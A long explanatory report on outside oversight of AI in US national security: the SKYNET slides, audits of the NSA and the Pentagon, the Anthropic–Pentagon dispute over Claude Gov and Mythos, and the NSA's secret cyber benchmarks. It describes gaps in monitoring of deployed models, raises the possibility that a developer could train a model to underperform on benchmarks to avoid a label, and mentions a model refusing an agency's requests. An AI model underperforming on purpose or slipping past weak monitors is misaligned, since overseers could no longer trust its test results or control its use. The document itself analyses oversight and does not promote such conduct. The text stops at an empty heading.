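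The ACLU had already lost a similar suit, over NSA surveillance. The judge in that suit found that the government had properly withheld documents under Exemptions 1, 3 or 5. *ACLU v. NSA* (Choi, Weeks and Hibbard, 2017) reports that the appeals court affirmed the decision in May 2019. The same court would hear an appeal in the AI case, so its 2019 decision gives the government a strong precedent. But the earlier suit did produce some documents, which the ACLU published.

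No final ruling in the AI case is known. In June 2025, Mealey's reported in *Parties* (2025) on two suits over the Pentagon's and the NSA's use of AI. The parties had told the courts that they were negotiating over the requests for records or that the government had already begun handing them over.

At least one of the documents the ACLU wanted is now public in some form. The DoD Office of Inspector General's web page for its *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) labels the report classified but links to a copy in the office's FOIA reading room, an online collection of released records. Copies released this way normally have the classified passages blacked out. The office doesn't say when it posted the copy or mention the ACLU's lawsuit, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit led to the release.

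### A leak: the SKYNET slides

Few public figures exist on how accurate any NSA model is. The best known come from slides about an NSA project called SKYNET, which the news site The Intercept published in May 2015. The slides were among the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. They date from around 2012, so they don't cover the NSA's present models or language models of any kind, but they offer a rare chance to see what an outsider could and could not conclude from real test results.

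SKYNET looked for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan. Careful couriers say little of interest on the phone, so the project ignored what people said and used metadata, the record of which phone contacted which, when, and from where. For each phone, software calculated dozens of features, such as how often its owner travelled, whether the owner stayed away overnight, whether the phone mostly received calls, and whether the owner frequently swapped SIM cards or handsets.

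A method called a random forest then combined the features into a score. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the features (for example, whthe phone visited Peshawar more than twice last month) and produces a result. The software builds each tree from a different random part of the data and averages the results, so one unusual tree has little influence on the score.

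The NSA knew the phones of only seven couriers. To test the method, its staff trained the model on six of them and checked how highly it scored the seventh. They compared the result with the scores of 100,000 phones picked at random, whose owners they presumed innocent. They then set the threshold where the model would catch half of the known couriers and counted the random phones that scored above it.

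At that threshold the model wrongly flagged 180 in every 100,000 of the random phones. When the staff added phones that appeared in intelligence reports to the training data, the rate fell to eight in 100,000. A lower threshold would have caught more couriers but also flagged more innocent people, so the rate of false flags and the rate of missed couriers need to be read together.

The dispute started when others applied these rates to a whole country. Ars Technica, a technology news site, calculated in February 2016 that if the model scored 55 million people with a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 99,000 people. At the lower rate of 0.008 per cent, it would wrongly flag 4,400. If 1,000 of the 55 million were couriers, the model would catch 500 of them, so about one flagged person in ten would be a courier at the lower rate, and only about one in 200 at the higher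 rate.

The rates may have been too optimistic. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the NSA's testing in the Ars Technica article, partly because the agency had so few known couriers to train and test on. With seven couriers, catching one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The lower false alarm rate is also uncertain because it is based on about eight phones.

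Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, had one of the highest scores. A slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied, and also noted that he worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden. Reporters who cover militants travel to the same places as couriers and contact some of the same people, and the metadata doesn't record their reasons for doing so.

Ars Technica's headline suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that there was no evidence for this. The slides did not link any score to a drone strike, and they looked to him like a research project whose output would go to analysts for further work.

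Another figure on the slides partly supports his reading. Of the 500 phones that the better version of the model ranked highest, 21 were already under NSA surveillance, while a random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one. The model had evidently learned something about who interested the agency. An analyst might reasonably have used such a list to decide whom to look into next, as long as they remembered that most people on it would be innocent.

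The slides are good evidence that a flag from SKYNET alone was a weak reason to suspect anyone, but they give little evidence of whether anyone died because of one. Settling that question would require knowing what safeguards came between the score and any action against a person, such as a second source of evidence or a supervisor's approval. The slides do not describe these safeguards, so the model's error rates were not enough to judge the system's safety.

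### Audits of the NSA and its neighbours

The Pentagon's inspector general, who audits the department with some independence from its management, announced an evaluation of AI in the NSA's signals intelligence in August 2020. It later ended that evaluation to start again jointly with the NSA's own inspector general. According to the ACLU's records request, the two offices announced the joint evaluation in August 2021 and issued their report on 17 October 2022.

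The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) includes a short unclassified account of its findings on the agency's use of AI. The inspectors found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI into its operations but needed to improve its inventory of AI capabilities. It also needed to improve how it developed, applied and communicated its requirements for documenting AI tools. The inspectors made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Pentagon.

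These record-keeping faults can weaken other safeguards. If the invented agency has no complete list of its models, its managers can't tell whether testers have examined every one. If nobody recorded that the test messages were all in two languages, an analyst who starts using the model on a third can't tell that it wasn't tested on that language. So in 2022 the NSA itself may have lacked some of the information that outsiders were asking for. The summary contains no error rates, no list of systems and no finding on whether any model worked as intended.

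It is unknown whether the NSA has since acted on the recommendations. The same semiannual report lists recommendations from 2011 that the agency had still not finished acting on twelve years later, so it may not have acted quickly on these either. But the inspector general's office reported no attempts by the agency to interfere with its work and no refusals to hand over records.

The government sometimes releases an audit without its most important number. POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes an inspector general's report on searches of intelligence data, which did not concern AI. NSA staff had used search terms that the agency's general counsel had not approved, but the government blacked out the number of searches that broke the rules. Separate compliance data showed that improper searches rose by 7.7 per cent in the period from June to November 2022.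 That percentage alone does not show whether the number rose from 13 to 14 or from 13,000 to 14,000.

Another US audit of AI in intelligence work, by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is somewhat more open. It examined the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The FBI had set up an AI ethics council and begun an inventory of its AI uses, but had not finished assessing what it needed. The DEA office was using a single AI tool, supplied by another intelligence agency. At least one agency evidently judged such a count safe to release, though the public shouldn't expect a similar one from the NSA, which has far more to hide than the DEA's small intelligence office.

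### The GAO's survey of Pentagon projects

The most recent audit covers the whole Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published it on 14 October 2026. The Senate had asked for a review in a report on the 2025 defence bill. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026), the GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each about one selected use of AI.

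The Pentagon is working on more than 300 AI projects. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten of them, asking how far they followed six "responsible AI" tenets that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The ten projects included tools for identifying battlefield targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report republished by the radio station KJZZ.

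Most of the officials said their teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six teams that identified a risk may be in better shape than the four that did not report any, because they have at least looked for one. The answers about monitoring are worrying even if another office will take over each system and has arranged to monitor it. Monitoring is much easier to build into a system during development than to add later, and developers who don't know whether it will happen may not design for it.

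A project can also fail to align with the tenets without breaking a rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo rather than a department instruction, although people building AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important. She added that some of the projects were at an early stage.

Ten projects are about 3 per cent of the total, which is too few to say much about the other 290 or more. Even in a random sample, four unaligned projects out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 per cent. The GAO did not select the ten at random, so the true share could lie outside that range. The answers came from officials involved in the projects, who may have judged their own work too generously. The survey shows that these gaps exist in some Pentagon projects, but not how common they are.

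The GAO's other findings don't depend on the sample. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four parts of the department told the GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period.

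These figures show a safeguard that exists on paper but lacks the staff to carry it out. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and give the council a charter. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Officials had also told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring, which is a better reason for doubt.

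Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its operators want. The GAO argued that responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster, which implies that Hegseth doesn't have to choose between speed and alignment.

None of this can be applied directly to the NSA, although it is part of the Pentagon. Neither Military Times nor NPR names an NSA project among the ten. The GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified activities, and if the figure of 300 comes from a similar list, it doesn't include the NSA's most sensitive models. The executive branch has also long disputed the GAO's authority to audit intelligence activities.

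### What Congress sees and may say

The intelligence committees of the House and Senate have far better access. By law, the executive branch must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, so a member could ask the NSA for a figure like the invented agency's miss rate and expect an answer. But the wording of the question matters. If a senator asked the invented agency how often its model misses an important message, an official could truthfully cite the original test and say one time in ten. To learn about the third language, the senator would have to ask what the agency now uses the model for and whether anyone has tested it for that use.

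Members of Congress also depend on what agencies choose to report. The 2022 joint evaluation found that the reports Congress required from the Pentagon's AI centre about its AI activities could be improved, so even official reporting left legislators imperfectly informed.

The Pentagon now uses AI to draft some of its reports to Congress. Emil Michael, who leads its research and engineering, said AI could draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). The time savings are attractive because the number of reports the department owes Congress has grown, from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Members may simply get their reports sooner if staff check the drafts carefully, but otherwise a committee could be relying on unverified AI text to judge how well the Pentagon checks its models.

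Members of Congress can't reveal classified information on their own authority. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in debate, but a member who reveals secrets that way could lose their committee seat. Each chamber's intelligence committee can vote to release classified material, after which the president has a chance to object. If the president objects, the full chamber has to decide. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to publish a memo on the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, after the president approved its release.

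Worried members of Congress tend to drop hints. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law. His hint was accurate, but the public could tell only that something was wrong until June 2013, when one of Snowden's documents showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk.

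On 21 September 2026, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in a letter that "recent events" had increased their concern that agencies were putting the adoption of AI ahead of effective governance. The passage that Military Times quotes doesn't identify those events. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he might know of classified incidents, but he could equally have meant events that were in the newspapers. Outsiders should probably worry slightly more because of who signed the letter, but they can't tell which agency or system to worry about.

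The United States also has a body meant to bridge this gap, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Its members have clearances and can publish reports on counterterrorism programmes. It held a public forum on AI in July 2024. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left the board without the quorum it needs to start new projects.

### A finding from Canada

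Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) is an independent body with access to classified files. One of its published reviews examined how the Canada Border Services Agency decides, before a flight lands, which passengers to inspect more closely. In one method, software compares each passenger's booking and travel-document data with combinations of characteristics that officers have chosen. This is simpler than machine learning, and many researchers wouldn't call it AI, but it would fit US law's broad definition of it.

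NSIRA found that the border agency did not document how it selected passengers well enough for a reviewer to verify that every decision complied with the legal restrictions. It also found that the agency could not always adequately justify the characteristics it relied on, which created a risk of discrimination. The public can see directly from these findings that a safeguard was failing, which it could not see from the summary of the NSA evaluation. The American evaluation of 2022 also found poor documentation. However, a border agency's targeting rules are much less secret than an NSA model, so NSIRA may not be as open about signals intelligence.

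The table sets out how far each channel has answered an outsider's four questions.

| Channel | Does a system exist? | What is it for? | Which safeguards apply? | Do they work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA statements | Yes, in general terms | Broad uses, such as identifying speakers | Human checking, without details | No evidence |
| FOIA and the ACLU suit | Sometimes; a Glomar response hides even this | Sought in the roadmaps and studies | Sought in the same records | Joint evaluation released in some form |
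| SKYNET slides | Yes, around 2012 | Finding couriers from phone records | Not described | Disputed error rates for the model; nothing on later checks |
| Inspectors general on the NSA | Yes, without a list | Signals intelligence | Requirements to document AI tools | Inventory and documentation needed improvement in 2022; accuracy unknown |
| GAO on the Pentagon | More than 300 projects | Targeting, surveillance and tactical decisions, among others | Six tenets in a memo | Gaps in some of ten selected projects; too few staff |
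| Congressional committees | Can find out in secret | Can find out in secret | Can find out in secret | Can ask; the public mostly gets hints |
| NSIRA on Canada's border agency | Yes | Selecting air passengers for inspection | Legal limits on selection | Records too poor to verify compliance |

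## Commercial AI models in classified use

When an agency buys an AI model instead of building one, outsiders gain a source of information that the agency doesn't control. Suppose the invented agency replaced its message-ranking model with a commercial frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Outsiders could read the developer's published test results, try the commercial version and make a fair guess at how well it handles the third language. They still wouldn't know how often it missed an important message in the agency's intercepts, and the developer might not know either.

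### Claude's route to a classified network

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, which describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A typical card covers how often the model complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and whether instructions hidden in a document can hijack it. It also gives estimates of how much the model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. The results apply to one version of the model, and some depend on filters the developer runs alongside it.

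Government customers may get a different version of a model from the one sold commercially. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis company, according to *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security customers. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said that the models refused less often when working with classified material and had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. But a model that refuses less often may well score differently on the same tests. No separate system card for Claude Gov is known, so readers can learn from the commercial card what Anthropic tests for, but they have to guess how Claude Gov scored.

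The fullest public account of how Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker monitoring, which records risk scores for prompts but can't block anything or change what the model does. Anthropic can't see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model, and it has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy.

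Suppose an analyst asked a model with these safeguards to compile profiles of journalists who had criticised the agency's director. The model's training might lead it to refuse. If it complied, the monitor might record a high risk score. Anthropic would not learn of the request, so the score would matter only if somebody at the agency, or at the contractor running the system, read it and acted on it. The public does not know who reads Claude Gov's scores, or whether anyone does.

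The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests. None of the results are public, though an outsider would probably learn more from them than from a system card, because the tasks are closer to the Pentagon's work.

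Once Claude Gov is in place, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change it, the company has to train a replacement. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a new model, but it couldn't recall the old one. It could also refuse to supply the next model. If it suspected a breach of the usage policy, it could sue, but it would need evidence from somebody else because it can't see the prompts.

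Agencies have good reasons for wanting this arrangement. A developer that could read the prompts would learn what an agency was investigating, and anyone who broke into the developer's network might learn it too. A developer with an off switch could disable the model in the middle of an operation, which is why NSPM-11 forbids suppliers from keeping one. The drawback is that the developer's staff, who probably know the model best, can't notice when it fails or when someone misuses it.

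An agency can also use a model through a service that the developer runs, as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* pointed out. The developer may have more control in that arrangement. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls between the company and the administration. The public doesn't know how those parts of the agency had been reaching the model, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic could have cut them off by itself.

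### The April 2026 report on Mythos

Anthropic announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's ability to attack computers too dangerous for a wider release. On 19 April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using the model, even though the Pentagon was telling a court that Anthropic's products threatened national security. Some of the story's claims are much better supported than others.

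| Claim or question | Basis in the Axios report | What was confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA was using Mythos Preview | Two unnamed sources | Nothing; Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond |
| Other parts of the Pentagon were using it more widely | One unnamed source | Nothing |
| The NSA was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named | One unnamed source | Nothing; Anthropic had named 12 of about 40 |
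| British counterparts of the NSA had access | Their own statements | Confirmed by them; access came through the UK's AI Security Institute |
| What the NSA used the model for | Unclear; other users mostly scanned their own systems for weaknesses | Nothing |
| Which safeguards applied to the NSA's use | Not covered | Nothing |

The lack of a denial is weak evidence that the story was true. A denial would have helped the Pentagon, because its position in court looked odd if one of its own agencies relied on the company. But security agencies routinely refuse to discuss their tools, so they might not have denied a false report either.

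Axios attributed the claim about wider use to one person, but Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, soon described Axios as "citing sources" for it. Reuters added that it could not immediately verify the report. Someone who read only the Reuters story could not have told which claim had two sources and which had one.

Later reporting has supported the central claim. In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to help it use and customise Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Clause Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims*. In August, according to Defense One, current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally. These accounts also relied on unnamed people, some of whom may have talked to more than one newspaper. Still, three outlets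 reported much the same thing over four months without any known denial, so the NSA very probably has used the model.

The district court's order mentions the NSA's deployment of Mythos in a section on undisputed facts, but the court attributed that information to news reports, so the order is not official confirmation. The order does contain a sworn statement from Anthropic that it had given unnamed "government partners" access, and the government offered no evidence to explain why it was working with a company it called a risk.

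The officials who spoke to the New York Times said the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether the Anthropic engineers were helping with active operations.

These uses call for different safeguards. When a model searches the military's own networks, staff need to keep it away from systems it might damage and check its findings before changing anything. When it examines a foreign network, someone also has to decide whether it may exploit the weaknesses it finds, and what happens if it reaches a hospital's computer. Outsiders know that Anthropic thought Mythos too dangerous to release widely, but they know almost nothing about how the NSA contains it. None of these reports describes a rule, test or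 log that the agency applies to the model.

### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

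Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may be legally able to buy location records and other commercial data about Americans. A model might be able to assemble that data into a profile of every adult in a city, which a few analysts couldn't do, and a clause allowing only "lawful" uses wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

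The Pentagon's main argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who supports its position, made the case in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president whose wars they oppose, but they have no such power over Amodei. The Pentagon also worried that a model trained to refuse some tasks might wrongly refuse one during a battle.

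The two sides even disagreed about a proposed compromise. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. Michael described this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The district court treated it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations. Both descriptions are reasonable, because an exception is more flexible than a ban, but a commander with minutes to stop a drone attack would not want to spend them calling the company.

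Anthropic had a stronger case on reliability than on who should have the final say. It had trained and tested the model, and the Pentagon produced little evidence that Claude could safely do what Anthropic said it couldn't. But a supplier's knowledge of its product doesn't give it democratic authority. Anthropic's strongest reply is that it asked only to decide what it sold, and never to control what the Pentagon did with other companies' models.

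On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

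Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

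### Contract terms that the dispute made public

In June 2024 Anthropic publicly announced exceptions to its usage policy that allowed selected agencies to use Claude for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence, and said its restrictions on weapons and malicious cyber operations remained. That announcement was badly out of date by early 2026. The district court found that by January the policy for the Pentagon's suppliers also allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection.

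The lawsuit also made public the negotiators' emails and the facts that monitoring on Claude Gov was limited and Anthropic couldn't see prompts. Much of this information comes from sworn statements by Anthropic staff, who had an interest in showing that the company couldn't interfere with a deployed model. The government had a strong interest in disproving that claim but offered no evidence against it, so on this point the statements are more reliable than an ordinary company announcement.

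The public account of the restrictions is still not entirely consistent. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those categories are much broader than the two limits on which the talks broke down. He may have meant older terms that Anthropic had offered to drop, or read the two limits more broadly than the company does. Publishing the full policy would settle the question.

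In the same interview, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. He said it did not use Claude for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. His answer leaves room for other uses, perhaps including the NSA's. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Michael's answer doesn't confirm that the department finished the move.

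### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It has won one case and lost the other.

The law at issue in California, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation violated section 3252.

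The government offered little evidence. Its reasons were all in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the penalties.

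The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's operation whenever it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, and that the law doesn't require a bad motive. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision.

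The two rulings are more compatible than the headlines suggested. By the time of the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit relied instead on the company's control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused the government's requests. In one known case, from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version and got refusals that Anthropic later worked to fix. That case is stronger evidence that agencies need the right version of a model than that the supplier is dangerous.

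Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a contractor that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions is not a supply chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction matters for safeguards because all developers shape what their models will and won't do, and on the majority's reading, a refusal the developer has openly disclosed can count as manipulation if the Pentagon objects to it.

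Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned the court on 20 October that this would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they also argued that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the review that the law requires. The Pentagon could reply that it only wants to choose its own safeguards and that developers can still restrict their models for everyone else. But a developer that wants military business now has a reason to keep its objections private or not raise them. If it did either, outsiders would learn less about both the model and the contract.

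On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request is known. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

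### The agreements with eight companies

In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. ExecutiveGov reports that the companies include OpenAI, Google and Oracle, and that the department has since put versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil. The public knows little about the terms of the agreements.

Hegseth's January order suggests that the contracts include an "any lawful use" clause. If they do, and contain no other limits, only the law and the department's own rules restrict how the Pentagon uses the models. The most important new rules for national security AI are not public. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) describes such contracts as taking over from laws and regulations in governing military AI. Unlike statutes, the contracts may become public only if the parties end up in court.

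The contracts may contain more safeguards than Hegseth's order implies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with a "safety layer" around its models. In an internal memo published by The Information, a news site, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". He runs a competitor and had just lost the business, so his opinion should carry somewhat less weight. An outsider would need to know what the layer blocks, who can turn it off and who sees its records to judge whether he was right.

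Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. Those vendors may have been content with the Pentagon's rules, won limits in private without calling them a condition, or wanted the contract more than the limits. The published facts are consistent with all three explanations, which have very different implications for risk.

Some of the models are also becoming less like their public versions. Vincent reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Further training can weaken refusals that a model learned earlier, even when the new examples are harmless, so testers need to repeat the safety tests afterwards. A system card published before the tuning can't show whether anyone repeated them.

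### The June 2026 order and the NSA's tests

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", gave the NSA a central role in testing commercial models. It required officials to develop a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The deadline was 1 August, 60 days after the order (DeCesare, 2026, *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean*). A benchmark is a standard set of tasks. For instance, testers might count how many of the same 50 protected computers each model breaks into.

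After consulting other offices, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order forbids a mandatory licence or approval process, so a developer can refuse access and still release its model.

Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that only part of the programme is voluntary. A company can decline to hand over its model, he wrote, but it can't decline the label or see the benchmark behind it. Breaking Defense (2026), which quoted him, noted that the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer might therefore not learn that the NSA had found its model unusually good at breaking into power stations, even though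 the developer would be best placed to act on the finding.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. If the tasks were public, a developer could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the label, and a list of successful attacks would show criminals what to try. But neither is a reason for the government to withhold a broad finding from the developer itself. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would open this benchmarking to outside assessors.

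The public knows very little about which developers are taking part. Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with developers were under way. Defense One reported that he did not name the developers or reveal whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. His remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running. The White House had told developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. No results from the NSA's tests are public.

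A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been more open about its partners. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI publicly agreed to let it test their models before release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements under President Biden, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. But in June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The letter doesn't confirm the reports, but if they are right, outsiders have lost a source of test results that came from neither the developers nor a security agency.

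Publishing all of the NSA's benchmark results would still leave most of an outsider's questions about the agency unanswered. The tests measure how dangerous a model could be to computer networks, whoever uses it. They don't measure how accurately it ranks intercepted messages or whether NSA staff use it lawfully. The agency both tests models for the government and uses them for intelligence, so it has two reasons to want a new model early. Its agreement with the developer would determine whether it may use a model it received for testing in its own operations, but no such agreement is public.

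## Google, hedge funds and other private developers

Hedge funds are much more like the NSA than Google is in keeping their safeguards for advanced AI secret, though critics sometimes group all three together.

### Google's framework and model cards

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions, for example by giving real help with a biological weapon. Staff test new models for such abilities and set alert thresholds below the critical levels to leave time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical level, a Google governance body must accept a written case that the precautions are adequate before the model's general release.

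The latest update extends Google's framework to manipulation, misalignment and models that Google uses internally, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute wants Google to make its thresholds measurable, and finds it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement. Outsiders can therefore read the procedure but can't predict how Google would settle a dispute between safety staff and management.

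Google also publishes model cards, which are short system cards that cover a model's training data, benchmark scores, limitations and safety tests. This routine lapsed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025, about three weeks before it published the six-page card. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, but the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a promise it had made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Because Google did publish the card, the episode is better evidence of haste than of concealment.

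### Google's marks in two indices

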